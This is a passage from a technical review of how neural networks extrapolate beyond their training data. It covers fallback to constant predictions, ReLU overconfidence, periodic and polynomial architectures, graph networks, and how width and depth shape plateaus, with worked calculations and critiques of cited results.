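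Kang and colleagues also give a theory for a simplified case. They consider a ReLU network without biases, trained in infinitely small steps on two classes labelled −1 and 1, with inputs of length at most 1. An earlier result shows that such training approaches a network with small weights that still classifies every example by a clear margin. Kang and colleagues argue that in a deep, wide network, each weight matrix then passes on almost nothing outside a single direction. An input whose representation misses this direction at any layer would give an output near zero. If the network has one bias, at the output, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the class boundary. This bias resembles the optimal constant solution if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

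The evidence for this mechanism comes from the measurements, because the printed theorem does not prove that the output shrinks. The theorem limits the average size of the output to C₀(ε + r), where ε is the remaining overlap with the favoured direction and C₀ is an upper bound on the product of the layers' spectral norms. The term r comes from an upper bound on the ratio between a matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and its spectral norm. This ratio is never below 1, so the limit is never below C₀, which the output cannot exceed anyway when the input has length at most 1. The proof also omits a factor of √2, and with that factor restored, the bound would allow two equally strong directions per layer.

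### ReLU classifiers become certain far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what looks like the opposite. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. Far enough out, the outputs of a ReLU network follow straight lines, f(αx) = αVx + a, where V and a depend only on the direction of x. Let vₖ be the row of V for class k, and choose the class for which vₖ·x is largest. Then

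pₖ(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(α(vₗ − vₖ)·x + aₗ − aₖ)), with the sum over all other classes l.

Every (vₗ − vₖ)·x is negative, so the sum tends to zero and the probability of class k tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, as long as no two rows of V are identical. GELU and SiLU classifiers also approach straight lines far away, so the same argument applies to them when the final slopes differ.

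Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes).

They also measured confidence, the probability of the most likely class, on unscaled images. Their averages help check the fallback claim. The last column gives the confidence of the optimal constant solution, which is the share of the most common class.

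| Trained on | Own test images | Other image datasets | Smoothed noise | Constant solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 49–82% | 46% | about 11% |
| SVHN | 98% | 72–73% | 72% | about 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74–80% | 83% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 53–59% | 61% | 1% |

Confidence was always lower on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but it stayed far above the constant solution. The two photograph networks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, were both more confident on noise than on any other unfamiliar dataset. These classifiers therefore tend towards the average answer but do not reach it.

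### Whether the two results conflict

A ReLU network whose only bias is at the output satisfies

f(αx) = α · s(x) + b.

When the signal s(x) is weak, b dominates and the network falls back on its constant. As α grows, the signal comes to dominate, however weak it was at first. The unfamiliar dog picture from earlier gets 28.5% at its normal size, but multiplying it by 18 would raise this to 99.9%. Kang and colleagues' theory excludes this case by limiting the input's length. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

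Ziomek and colleagues suggest a related explanation in terms of the neural tangent kernel. With very many inputs, the ReLU kernel is roughly constant as long as the inputs are not too large, and most of the unfamiliar inputs may lie in that region. The kernel formula for the average trained network shows why this leads to the average label. Suppose the kernel equals c between any two different inputs and c + δ between an input and itself. For a new input, the formula gives

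f̄(x) = ȳ · nc/(nc + δ),

where ȳ is the average of the n training labels. Once n is large, this is practically ȳ.

Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer, and divide its inputs by the square root of their number, as Ziomek and colleagues do. Suppose all training inputs have length 1 after this division and are at right angles to one another, as random inputs in high dimension nearly are. Then c = 0.94 and δ = 1.06. Given 1,000 examples, the prediction for a new input at right angles to all of them is within about 0.1% of the average label, ȳ. Multiplying that input by 2, 10 and 100 gives predictions of 1.15ȳ, 2.9ȳ and 24ȳ, and the predictions keep growing without limit as the input gets larger.

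This example is extreme because even a new input from the training distribution would get the average label. Real photographs resemble one another, which lets a network learn from them. They also have no negative pixel values, so their inner products are positive unless someone subtracts the mean first.

Keeping images at a fixed size does not remove the conflict entirely. Hein and colleagues cut every pixel value above 1 in their enlarged noise images back to 1. The results were valid images, but more than 98% of them still got a confidence above 95%. At the CIFAR-10 factor of 8.1, this cut makes about 88% of the pixel values equal to 1, so the images are almost white. When Hein and colleagues instead adjusted noise images slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, the average confidence reached 100% on all four datasets. Fallback thus depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

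### The constant is not a tanh plateau

A tanh network also approaches a constant far from its data, but that constant need not be near the average label. In the settlement experiment, the true curve averages about 37 mm over the first two years, while the tanh network levelled off at about 60 mm.

The two constants have opposite causes. A plateau forms when the first-layer units receive very large inputs and saturate, whereas the fallback occurs when the signal is too small to matter. For a tanh network with one input and one hidden layer, the constants are

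β + Σ aⱼ sgn(wⱼ) on the far right, and β + Σ aⱼ tanh(bⱼ) when the input contributes nothing.

Only the second consists entirely of biases passed through the network, and nothing in training makes either of them exactly equal to the average label.

### Nearly every test image lies outside the hull

New images almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training inputs. To explain this, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point becomes almost certain to fall outside the hull of N points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and inside it if N is above that threshold. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points.

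A calculation with normally distributed data shows why. In 100 dimensions, a typical new point x has length 10. It lies outside the hull if every training point xᵢ satisfies xᵢ·x < x·x, because a flat surface then separates x from all of them. A training point violates this condition only if a standard normal number exceeds 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Even a million training points would almost never include one that violates it.

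Most test images still fell outside the hull when Balestriero and colleagues used features from inside a trained network. With 30 of the 512 features of a network trained on ImageNet, the hull contained 14% of MNIST test images, 1% of ImageNet's and none of CIFAR's. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when training and test data share a distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) called the hull test useless when there are more dimensions than observations.

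Whether an input lies inside the hull therefore doesn't tell us whether a network will fall back on its average answer. Ordinary CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull, yet the classifier of Hein and colleagues was 95% confident on them. A double exposure of two training photographs lies inside it, even though such a picture may never occur in the training distribution. The claim by Kang and colleagues makes sense only if extrapolation means prediction on inputs that are improbable under that distribution. *Over-parameterization* (2022) keeps the hull definition but describes the extent of extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", which suggests that an input's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it lies inside or outside.

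### Making the default a cautious one

Because the optimal constant solution depends on the loss, a designer can choose what the network falls back on. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task where the reward is 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared loss to predict the reward for each option, then selected the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on the average rewards abstains.

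On four image datasets this network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and it increasingly outperformed an ordinary classifier that always named a class. The comparison favours the network, because a user could also make the ordinary classifier abstain unless its confidence exceeds 80%. Naming a class is better than abstaining, on average, only if the probability of being right is above that threshold. Kang and colleagues included such a threshold only in a reference method whose confidence they had adjusted using the unfamiliar test data.

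If a network has no cautious option, falling back on the average answer can hide an error. Rocha and colleagues (2026) accepted the finding for networks with many inputs but did not retest it. They consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than a diverging prediction, because people are less likely to suspect it. For example, if a network that estimates age from photographs predicts 40 for an unfamiliar photograph of a child, the prediction gives no sign of the error.

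### Language models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Developers train such a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the desired answers. Kang and colleagues called a question unfamiliar if the model answered it poorly before fine-tuning.

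In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the labels for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C. This default followed the unfamiliar examples alone, since the average over all the training labels would have included A and D.

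A second experiment, with short factual questions, distinguished the two explanations more clearly. When the unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Its use of the answer did not depend on familiarity when the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to training questions at random.

In reinforcement learning, the default answer also depended on the rewards. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, random guessing among four options scores −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, models increasingly guessed if they lost 3 points for abstaining, and increasingly abstained if they lost nothing for it.

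These results are only loosely about extrapolation, because the new questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, which already included unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning therefore directly rewarded the model for giving the best blind guess when it lacked the knowledge to answer. The image networks' fallback, by contrast, had to arise from training on familiar images alone.

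## Fifth view: only a model with the right built-in form extrapolates

According to the fifth view, a network extrapolates only if its built-in form matches the target. The designer fixes this form before training by choosing the activation functions, how the units combine, and which features to compute from the raw inputs. If the form can express the target, training only has to find the right constants. Otherwise, the network may still approximate the target inside the training range, but the approximation becomes inaccurate outside it.

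The settlement curve shows how much one feature can do. Instead of giving a network the time t, compute u = e^(−βt) and fit a straight line in u,

S = A − B·u.

The true curve has exactly this form when β = 0.5, with A = B = 100. Least-squares fits to the noise-free curve over the first two years give:

| β in the feature | RMSE, years 0–2 | Prediction, year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 mm | 149 mm |
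| 0.5 | 0 mm | 99.3 mm |
| 1 | 2.2 mm | 69 mm |

With the right β, the model predicts every later year from two constants. If β is wrong by a factor of two, the model still levels off as the soil does, but its prediction for year 10 is off by 30 to 50 mm.

### Periodic targets

Tanh and ReLU networks cannot continue a sine wave, because their tails are flat or straight. Ziyin and colleagues therefore designed an activation that contains a wave, called Snake:

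Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a = x + 1/(2a) − cos(2ax)/(2a).

The constant a sets the frequency. The x term is there because networks of plain sine units are hard to train. Their loss has many local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck. Snake's slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function never decreases.

They proved that a network with one hidden layer of Snake units can come arbitrarily close to any well-behaved continuous periodic function on the whole line, whereas Cybenko's theorem covers only a bounded region. The proof rests on a pair of units with opposite weights:

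Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = (2/a) sin²(ax) = (1 − cos 2ax)/a.

The straight parts cancel and leave a pure cosine, and shifting the inputs gives sine waves too. A Fourier series writes a periodic function as a sum of sines and cosines, so 4m Snake units can reproduce the series' first m frequencies exactly.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and small errors in the weights can cause large errors far outside the training range. A network whose frequency is 1% too high is half a period out of phase with its target after 50 periods. The network also contains the line x·Σcⱼwⱼ, where cⱼ are the output weights and wⱼ are the input weights. The terms in this sum must cancel exactly, since a leftover slope of 0.01 adds 1 to the prediction at x = 100.

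In their main test on measured data, Ziyin and colleagues used weekly mean temperatures from the Japanese island of Minamitorishima, starting in April 2008. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and let training adjust Snake's parameter a. The Snake network fitted the record and continued it with the correct yearly period. The tanh and ReLU networks did not even fit the training data, so the comparison reflects differences in training as much as differences in extrapolation.

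On the 25 body-temperature readings mentioned earlier, the Snake network's predictions stayed between 35.5 and 37.5 °C. The average predicted day peaked at about 4 p.m. and reached its low at about 4 a.m., as human body temperature does, although the record contained no readings between midnight and 8 a.m. This task had no test set.

The risk of building in a wave is that the network will continue a cycle whether or not the target has one, as a third test shows. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on daily values of the Wilshire 5000, an index of US share prices, from 1995 to January 2020. From February to May 2020, the Snake network had the lowest error, 0.0089 against 0.0113 for ReLU. It then predicted a long recession ending around early 2022, but US share prices passed their previous high in August 2020 and kept rising through 2021.

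### Finding the frequency

The user also needs a rough idea of the frequency. Ziyin and colleagues recommend setting a between 5 and 50 for periodic tasks and to about 0.5 for ordinary tasks such as image classification. When they trained networks on sin x + (sin 4x)/4, the network with a = 1 treated the faster wave as noise, while the one with a = 16 learned it.

A short calculation shows why training has trouble finding a frequency by itself. Suppose the target is sin ωx, the data fill the interval from −T to T, and the model is sin νx, with only ν to learn. If the interval contains many periods, the mean squared error is approximately

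1 − sin(dT)/(dT), with d = ν − ω.

The error is zero at d = 0 and rises to a peak where |d|T = 4.49. There are shallower valleys beyond the peak, and gradient descent that starts in one of them stays there. If the data cover five periods on each side of zero, ωT = 10π, so the starting frequency must be within 14% of the true one. A longer record determines the frequency more precisely but narrows the valley around it, so the starting frequency must be closer still. The x term in Snake doesn't remove the shallower valleys, because it is the same for every value of a.

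Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, saw this when they trained a single Snake unit on data from a Snake function with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Few runs found the true value, and most settled in nearby local minima. In larger Snake networks, training often raised the units' frequencies instead of finding the target's. At high frequency the wave in Snake is small, so each unit is almost a straight line, and the network can fit the data without learning the period.

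They then compared many kinds of network on signals built from square waves, sawtooth waves, sines and similar pieces, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The networks trained on five periods on either side of zero and had to predict the next five in each direction. The table gives mean squared errors. GRU is a recurrent network, which predicts each value from the ones just before it. The period search is described at the end of this section.

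| Network | Periodic signal | With noise in training | With an added trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine units | 0.209 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| x + sin x units | 5.095 | 0.399 | 0.486 |
| Snake, a fixed | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.441 |
| Snake, a learned | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.498 |
| GRU | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.026 |
| Period search | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.006 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.5 on a pure sine wave of height 1, and about 0.25 on a product of two unrelated ones, so the Snake networks may have done little better than a constant. All five printed error measures for sine units are the same in the noise test as in the trend test, which suggests a copying mistake. The conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, since the GRU did far better than Snake in every test.

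Later designs also build in waves. *FAN: Fourier Analysis Networks* (Dong et al., 2024) puts sine and cosine units beside ordinary ones in each layer. Training still has to find their frequencies, so the valleys in the loss should cause difficulty there too.

### Polynomial targets

Networks that multiply the outputs of their layers have a polynomial form built in. When Wu and colleagues trained one on x³ + x² − 10x + 5, it stayed close to the target outside the training range, while an ordinary network continued in a straight line. The polynomial network also followed cos 2x better than the ordinary one for a while, but no polynomial can follow it for long, because every polynomial except a constant grows without limit.

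As with straight lines, the training data must cover enough directions. On the target x₁² + x₂², the network with products extrapolated correctly when the training points surrounded the origin, but failed when x₁ and x₂ were both always positive in training.

Wu and colleagues also state a theorem that an infinitely wide network of degree two learns any quadratic target with d inputs exactly if the training set contains d perpendicular unit vectors and their negatives. This holds for one input but cannot hold for two. With two inputs, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) form such a training set. The target x₁x₂ equals zero at all four points, and so does the target that is zero everywhere. Both targets give the same training data and therefore the same average network, which cannot match both.

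A model whose built-in form includes the target function can still extrapolate badly if that form also includes many other functions. When Xu and colleagues used the activation z² to learn quadratic targets, networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but networks with three did not. Each hidden layer doubles the degree, so the deeper networks are polynomials of degree up to eight. A leftover term of 10⁻⁶x⁸ adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the output between −1 and 1, but adds 100 at x = 10.

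Wu and colleagues also tested products on a less artificial task. The networks saw pictures of two handwritten digits and had to output the result of a sum. They trained on 90 of the 100 possible digit pairs and were tested on the other ten. Products raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on the unseen pairs from 62% to 83%. When answers wrong by one also counted as correct, accuracy rose only from 95% to 96%, so products mainly corrected errors of one.

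### Graph networks and shortest paths

Some networks extrapolate well on problems that look much harder than fitting a parabola. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. A graph network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it from its neighbours' lists, using the same small MLP at every node. Earlier researchers had trained graph networks to find shortest paths on small graphs and found that they also worked on much larger ones.

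Xu and colleagues explain this by comparing the network with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths. Let dₖ(u) be the length of the shortest route from the start to node u in at most k steps, and w(v, u) the length of the edge from v to u. The algorithm repeats

dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)].

The graph network repeats

hₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of MLP(hₖ₋₁(u), hₖ₋₁(v), w(v, u)).

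The two match if the MLP learns to add two numbers. Addition is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions if their training data are varied enough. The designer has built in the only nonlinear step, the minimum. Many graph networks add up the neighbours' contributions instead. Their MLPs would have to recover a minimum from a sum, which requires strongly curved functions that an MLP won't extrapolate correctly.

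In the experiments, graph networks with a built-in minimum operation predicted shortest paths much better than networks without one on graphs with unfamiliar structures and edge lengths. The built-in operation made less difference inside the training range, because an MLP can approximate the minimum there.

The training graphs mattered too. In a simpler task, the network had to find the largest number of neighbours that any node has, called the maximum degree. Xu and colleagues prove that a one-layer graph network with a built-in maximum learns this exactly, in the infinite-width limit, if four quantities vary independently across the training graphs:

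- the maximum degree,
- the minimum degree,
- the maximum degree times the number of nodes that have it,
- the minimum degree times the number of nodes that have it.

If every training graph is a ring of n nodes, these are 2, 2, 2n and 2n. The first two are always equal, as are the last two, so the network cannot learn from this data to distinguish the maximum from the minimum. Networks trained only on rings did extrapolate worse.

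Features can supply the nonlinear step as well. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the motion of bodies under gravity. The pull of body v on body u is proportional to

m(v) · (x(v) − x(u)) / ‖x(v) − x(u)‖³,

where m is mass and x is position. Networks that received only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. When the researchers attached this expression to each edge as a feature, the errors fell. The feature added no information, since the network could already have computed it from its other inputs, but the MLP now had only linear functions to learn. It did require the researchers to know Newton's law of gravitation.

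### Setting the tail by hand

A designer who knows only how the target behaves far from the data can build in just that behaviour. Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg do this for pricing financial derivatives, where a price's behaviour at extreme inputs is often known. Their model is the sum of a fixed function that has the known behaviour at extreme inputs and a network whose output fades to zero far from the data. If an engineer knew that the building would eventually settle by 100 mm, a model built this way would approach 100 mm regardless of what the network had learned.

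Hsieh proposed a tail for cases where nobody knows the right one. His method continues the network in a straight line from the edge of the data. For an input x far outside, it finds the nearest training input n, then a second point s further back on the same line. If n lies at distance D from x and s lies δD behind n, the continuation is

f(n) + [f(n) − f(s)]/δ.

Hsieh computed this with δ = 0.25 and 0.5, made two similar estimates along the line towards the centre of the data, and took the median of these four values and the network's own prediction.

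The method removed most of the very bad predictions in his environmental datasets. In the record of Canada's Stave River, the snow store reached the equivalent of 231 mm of water in the test period, compared with a maximum of 64 mm in training. The networks greatly overestimated the river's flow and linear regression underestimated it, but the straight continuation did well. Across all the datasets, its typical error tended to be lower than linear regression's, though it was no better at ranking high and low values.

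Hsieh justifies the straight line by its simplicity and says it carries no guarantee. On the settlement curve, even a line with the exact value and slope at year 2 would give 210 mm at year 10, an error of 111 mm, compared with 39 mm for the tanh network.

### Structural variability

Dakhmouche and Gorji look for a general property that separates good extrapolators from bad ones. They describe each function by the differential equation it satisfies. Sine and cosine both satisfy y″ = −y, so they count as the same kind of building block. A model has more structural variability if its building blocks satisfy equations of different orders and types.

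Their first proposition is that, without enough variability, some smooth target fits the data arbitrarily closely yet lies arbitrarily far from every function the model can produce. The proof assumes that all the model's blocks satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whatever the weights.

Tanh networks don't meet this condition. The solutions of such an equation are sums of terms like xᵏe^(λx), where λ may be complex. These terms have no poles, but tanh does, so even a single tanh unit with a nonzero weight isn't a solution. The unit y = tanh(wx + b) satisfies the nonlinear equation y′ = w(1 − y²), which changes with w.

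Dakhmouche and Gorji add that the proof works for any family inside a closed linear space smaller than the space of all continuous functions on the interval. But by the universal approximation theorem, sums of tanh units come arbitrarily close to every continuous function there, so no smaller closed linear space contains all tanh units. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why tanh networks fail.

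The proof also has a gap, because it starts from a function outside the family and changes its value by at most ε/n at each of the n data points, which cannot bring it close to the data unless it was already close. One can repair this by starting with a smooth function that fits the data and adding a large multiple of another smooth function that is zero at every data point and lies outside the family. But the repaired proof shows only that the data allow many continuations, which is already part of the second view.

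A more serious problem is that the proposition does apply to models that extrapolate perfectly. Every curve A − Be^(−0.5t) satisfies y″ + 0.5y′ = 0. This family has very little structural variability, yet it predicts the settlement curve at all later times. Extrapolation depends on having the right structure, and variety is useful only because it makes that more likely.

To test the idea, Dakhmouche and Gorji added together sigmoid networks of different depths and compared the sum with a standard sigmoid network. These are the mean squared errors outside the training range:

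| Target | Standard network | Sum of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The sum did much better than the standard network on the sine but about four times worse on tanh, which levels off as the standard network does. On electricity data, its error averaged over three runs was 11.5 against the standard network's 15.0 over the shortest forecast window, but 12.0 against 12.2 over the longest. A sum of sigmoid networks is still a sigmoid network and still levels off, so it cannot continue a sine wave for long. The paper does not compare the sum with a standard network of the same total size, so it is unclear whether the mixture of depths caused the improvement.

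### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues state the fifth view in its strictest form: a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. They call this exactness at inference, and high accuracy is not enough to meet it. A ReLU network of ten units fitted to x² between −1 and 4 has an error of up to 0.27. Adding units reduces the error but never removes it, because straight pieces cannot equal a curve. The same kind of network can fit a linear target exactly, which is how they explain its success there.

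The criterion allows continuous answers. A calculation that adds up probabilities correctly is exact even though its values are continuous, and rounding a fitted network's output to yes or no does not make it exact. For systems with several parts, Rocha and colleagues add that an output has the limits of every fitted part used to compute it. Suppose a designer builds a force model that treats all directions alike but uses an MLP to learn how the force depends on distance. The model will be right in directions that were missing from its training data, but wrong at distances that were missing.

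One objection is that the criterion just restates success. If we know the process that generated the data, we can compare the model's predictions with it directly. If we don't, our only evidence of structural equivalence may be that the model keeps predicting correctly. The rule about parts partly answers this objection, because we can apply it by inspecting the architecture before the model makes any predictions.

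The criterion is more useful for ruling models out than for confirming that they will extrapolate. We can tell without an experiment that a ReLU network will eventually diverge from a parabola. But a model with the right form can still have the wrong constants, like the sine wave with a frequency 1% too high. The word "only" is also too strong if a moderate error counts as success. The aircraft-wing network of Adcock and colleagues, for example, kept improving outside its training range without containing the wing formula.

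### Whether the designer must know the answer

The main objection to this view is a practical one, that someone must know the target's form beforehand to build it in, which leaves little for the network to learn. Xu and colleagues accept part of this, writing that finding the right nonlinear steps often requires expert knowledge or an extensive search over models. Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that current architectures become exact only because people supply the structure.

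One answer is to search for the form. Belcak and Wattenhofer's period search is a simple example. Each candidate model has its own guess p for the period. It sends the remainder of x after division by p to a small ReLU network, sends x itself to a linear unit, and combines the two outputs. The remainder always lies between 0 and p, so the ReLU network's inputs stay within its training range. The search starts with eight guesses. In each of ten rounds, it keeps the models with the lowest validation loss and places new guesses between theirs. It had the lowest errors in the table of periodic networks, without using any data from outside the training range.

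The search was easier because the starting guesses lay in the same range as the true periods, between 0.5 and 1, and because the designers had already decided that the signal was a repeating pattern plus a straight trend.

Equation learners search more widely. *Extrapolation and Learning Equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced them, and *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo, Lampert and Martius, 2018) developed them further. Wu and colleagues describe them as networks that combine linear maps with units such as sine, cosine and multiplication, so a trained network can amount to an ordinary formula. Symbolic regression searches directly through formulas built from a list of operations, and Dakhmouche and Gorji cite biological applications in which such methods extrapolated better.

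With these methods the designer needs to know only a list of possible ingredients, not the answer itself, but the list must contain the right ones. Sines, cosines and products alone cannot produce the exponential in the settlement formula, for example. The search also chooses among candidate formulas using only data from inside the training range, so the candidates must differ there. Ten periods of a signal are enough to show that a candidate has the wrong period. In the settlement example, 20 readings with 2 mm of noise would nearly always rule out β = 1 and usually rule out β = 0.25.

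They would not rule out a different formula that is just as short:

S = 160.7t/(t + 3.08).

This hyperbola has two constants, like the true formula, and stays within 0.4 mm of the true curve from year 0 to year 2. It predicts 123 mm at year 10 and levels off at 161 mm. The engineer cannot choose between the curves using the readings or a preference for simple formulas. Knowing how the soil drains might help, and so might waiting, since by year 5 the true curve has reached 92 mm and the hyperbola 99 mm.

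## Do width and depth change what happens outside the range?

A wider or deeper tanh network still ends in a plateau, because the limit theorem holds for networks of every size. Width and depth could change the plateau's height, how far from the data it starts, and the shape of the curve before it.

### Width raises the ceiling

Each tanh unit lies between −1 and 1, so a network with one hidden layer of m units satisfies

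|f(x)| ≤ |β| + Σ|aⱼ| for every x.

Every added unit raises this ceiling, but the plateau can lie far below it. Suppose β is zero and the output weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, a common choice at initialization. The average of |aⱼ| is then about 0.80/√m, so the ceiling is about 0.80√m. The plateau on the far right is Σ aⱼ sgn(wⱼ), a sum of m independent terms with variance 1/m each, so its variance is 1 at any width. When m grows from 64 to 10,000, the ceiling rises from about 6.4 to 80, but the plateau's typical size stays at 1.

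Training can move the plateau with very small changes to the output weights. If each output weight moves by 1/m in the direction of sgn(wⱼ), the plateau rises by 1. With 10,000 units, each weight changes by only 0.0001, compared with a typical size of 0.01.

Width also has little effect on how soon an untrained network comes close to its plateau. Draw the input weights uniformly between −1 and 1 and leave out the biases. The smallest of 64 weights is about 1/65 on average, so the last unit saturates only near x = 195. With 10,000 units, that distance is about 30,000. But each late unit contributes little in a wide network. The typical remaining difference from the plateau at distance x is

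√[(1/x) ∫₀ˣ (1 − tanh s)² ds] ≈ 0.62/√x,

which does not contain m. It is about 0.20 at x = 10 and 0.06 at x = 100 for any width.

### Depth adds turns before the plateau

In a deeper tanh network, the same ceiling applies to the units of the last hidden layer, so adding layers does not raise it. A small example shows how the layers determine the plateau. Let the first layer have two units with input weights 2 and −1 and no biases. Far to the right their outputs are 1 and −1, and far to the left −1 and 1. Let the second layer compute

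A = tanh(h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.2) and B = tanh(0.3h₁ − 0.8h₂ − 0.1),

and let the output be 2A − B. On the far right, A = tanh 0.7 = 0.604 and B = tanh 1 = 0.762, so the plateau is at 0.447. On the far left, A = tanh(−0.3) and B = tanh(−1.2), and the plateau is at 0.251. Only the signs of the first-layer weights matter for these two heights. Changing the weights to 0.02 and −0.01 would leave both plateaus at the same height but put them a hundred times further away.

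The later layers receive x only through the first layer's outputs. Depth allows the network to change direction many times while those outputs are still changing, but once they have practically stopped, the network can hardly change direction.

To see how many, let the first layer be a single unit, h = tanh x, and let each later layer approximate the cubic g(h) = 4h³ − 3h, which a few tanh units can do closely between −1 and 1. As h goes from −1 to 1, g rises from −1 to 1, falls back to −1 and rises to 1 again. Each such layer therefore triples the number of rising and falling stretches. After L of them the network has 3^L stretches and 3^L − 1 turns:

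| Layers after the first | Turns in total | Turns outside −1 to 1 | Distance of the outermost turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 26 | 12 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 80 | 36 | 3.94 |

The plateaus are at about −1 and 1 in every row. An extra layer triples the number of stretches but moves the outermost turn only about 1.1 further out. The slope of g at h = 1 is 9, so each extra layer multiplies the difference from the plateau by nine. That difference shrinks like e^(−2x), so a further distance of (ln 9)/2 ≈ 1.10 is enough to offset the extra layer.

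A single wide layer can produce as many turns, but it needs more units. With steep units whose output weights alternate in sign, 80 turns take 81 units.

The example shows only what depth makes possible. Its deepest network also turns 44 times between −1 and 1, so it would not fit a gently curving target there.

### Order and chaos in random tanh networks

Typical deep networks do not necessarily turn so often. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks with random weights. They drew each weight with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer, and each bias with variance σ_b².

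As a signal passes through such a network, the mean squared input to a layer's units soon settles at a value q*, often within four layers. Take two inputs that produce slightly different signals. The slopes of the tanh units shrink the difference, and the next weights stretch it. On average, one layer multiplies the squared difference by

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[tanh′(√q* z)²],

where z is a standard normal number. If χ₁ is below 1, small differences fade from layer to layer, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If χ₁ is above 1, small differences grow and the network is chaotic.

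For networks without biases, their formulas give these values:

| σ_w | χ₁ | Factor for a small difference over ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | about 76 |

Poole and colleagues also sent a circle of inputs through simulated networks. With large weights, the circle became more tangled in deeper layers. They proved that in the chaotic case its total curvature grows exponentially with depth, but not with width.

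With several inputs, two neighbouring directions can give first-layer outputs that differ in only a few signs. The results above imply that a deep ordered network would make the plateaus in those directions nearly equal, whereas a deep chaotic one could make them very different. In both networks, two distant points along the same direction give the same final output if the first layer gives them the same output, however many layers follow.

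The theory describes networks before training, so the initial weights matter. PyTorch's default weights correspond to σ_w = 0.58, which is in the ordered region. The Xavier method, another common choice, gives the weights a variance of 2/(units in + units out). Between layers of equal width, this gives σ_w = 1, which is on the border of that region if the biases start at zero.

### Physics-informed networks just beyond their training times

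Some of the most direct experiments on size use physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. A PINN learns to satisfy a differential equation together with its initial and boundary conditions. For an equation ∂u/∂t + 𝒩(u) = 0, where 𝒩(u) collects the terms with spatial derivatives, the training loss is

L = average of (f − u)² at the start and the boundaries + average of (∂f/∂t + 𝒩(f))² at the collocation points.

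The collocation points are chosen places and times inside the training range. The true solution does not have to be known there, because the second term only measures how closely f obeys the equation.

One might expect a network that has learned the equation to keep obeying it. Kumar tested this on a damped oscillator,

u″ + 4u′ + 400u = 0,

which completes about three oscillations per second as it dies away. His PINN had three layers of 32 tanh units, ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds and 30 collocation points spread over the first second. It matched the exact solution up to t = 1, then drifted away, and had lost the oscillation by t = 2. The equation enters the loss only at the collocation points, so the loss puts no direct constraint on the network at later times.

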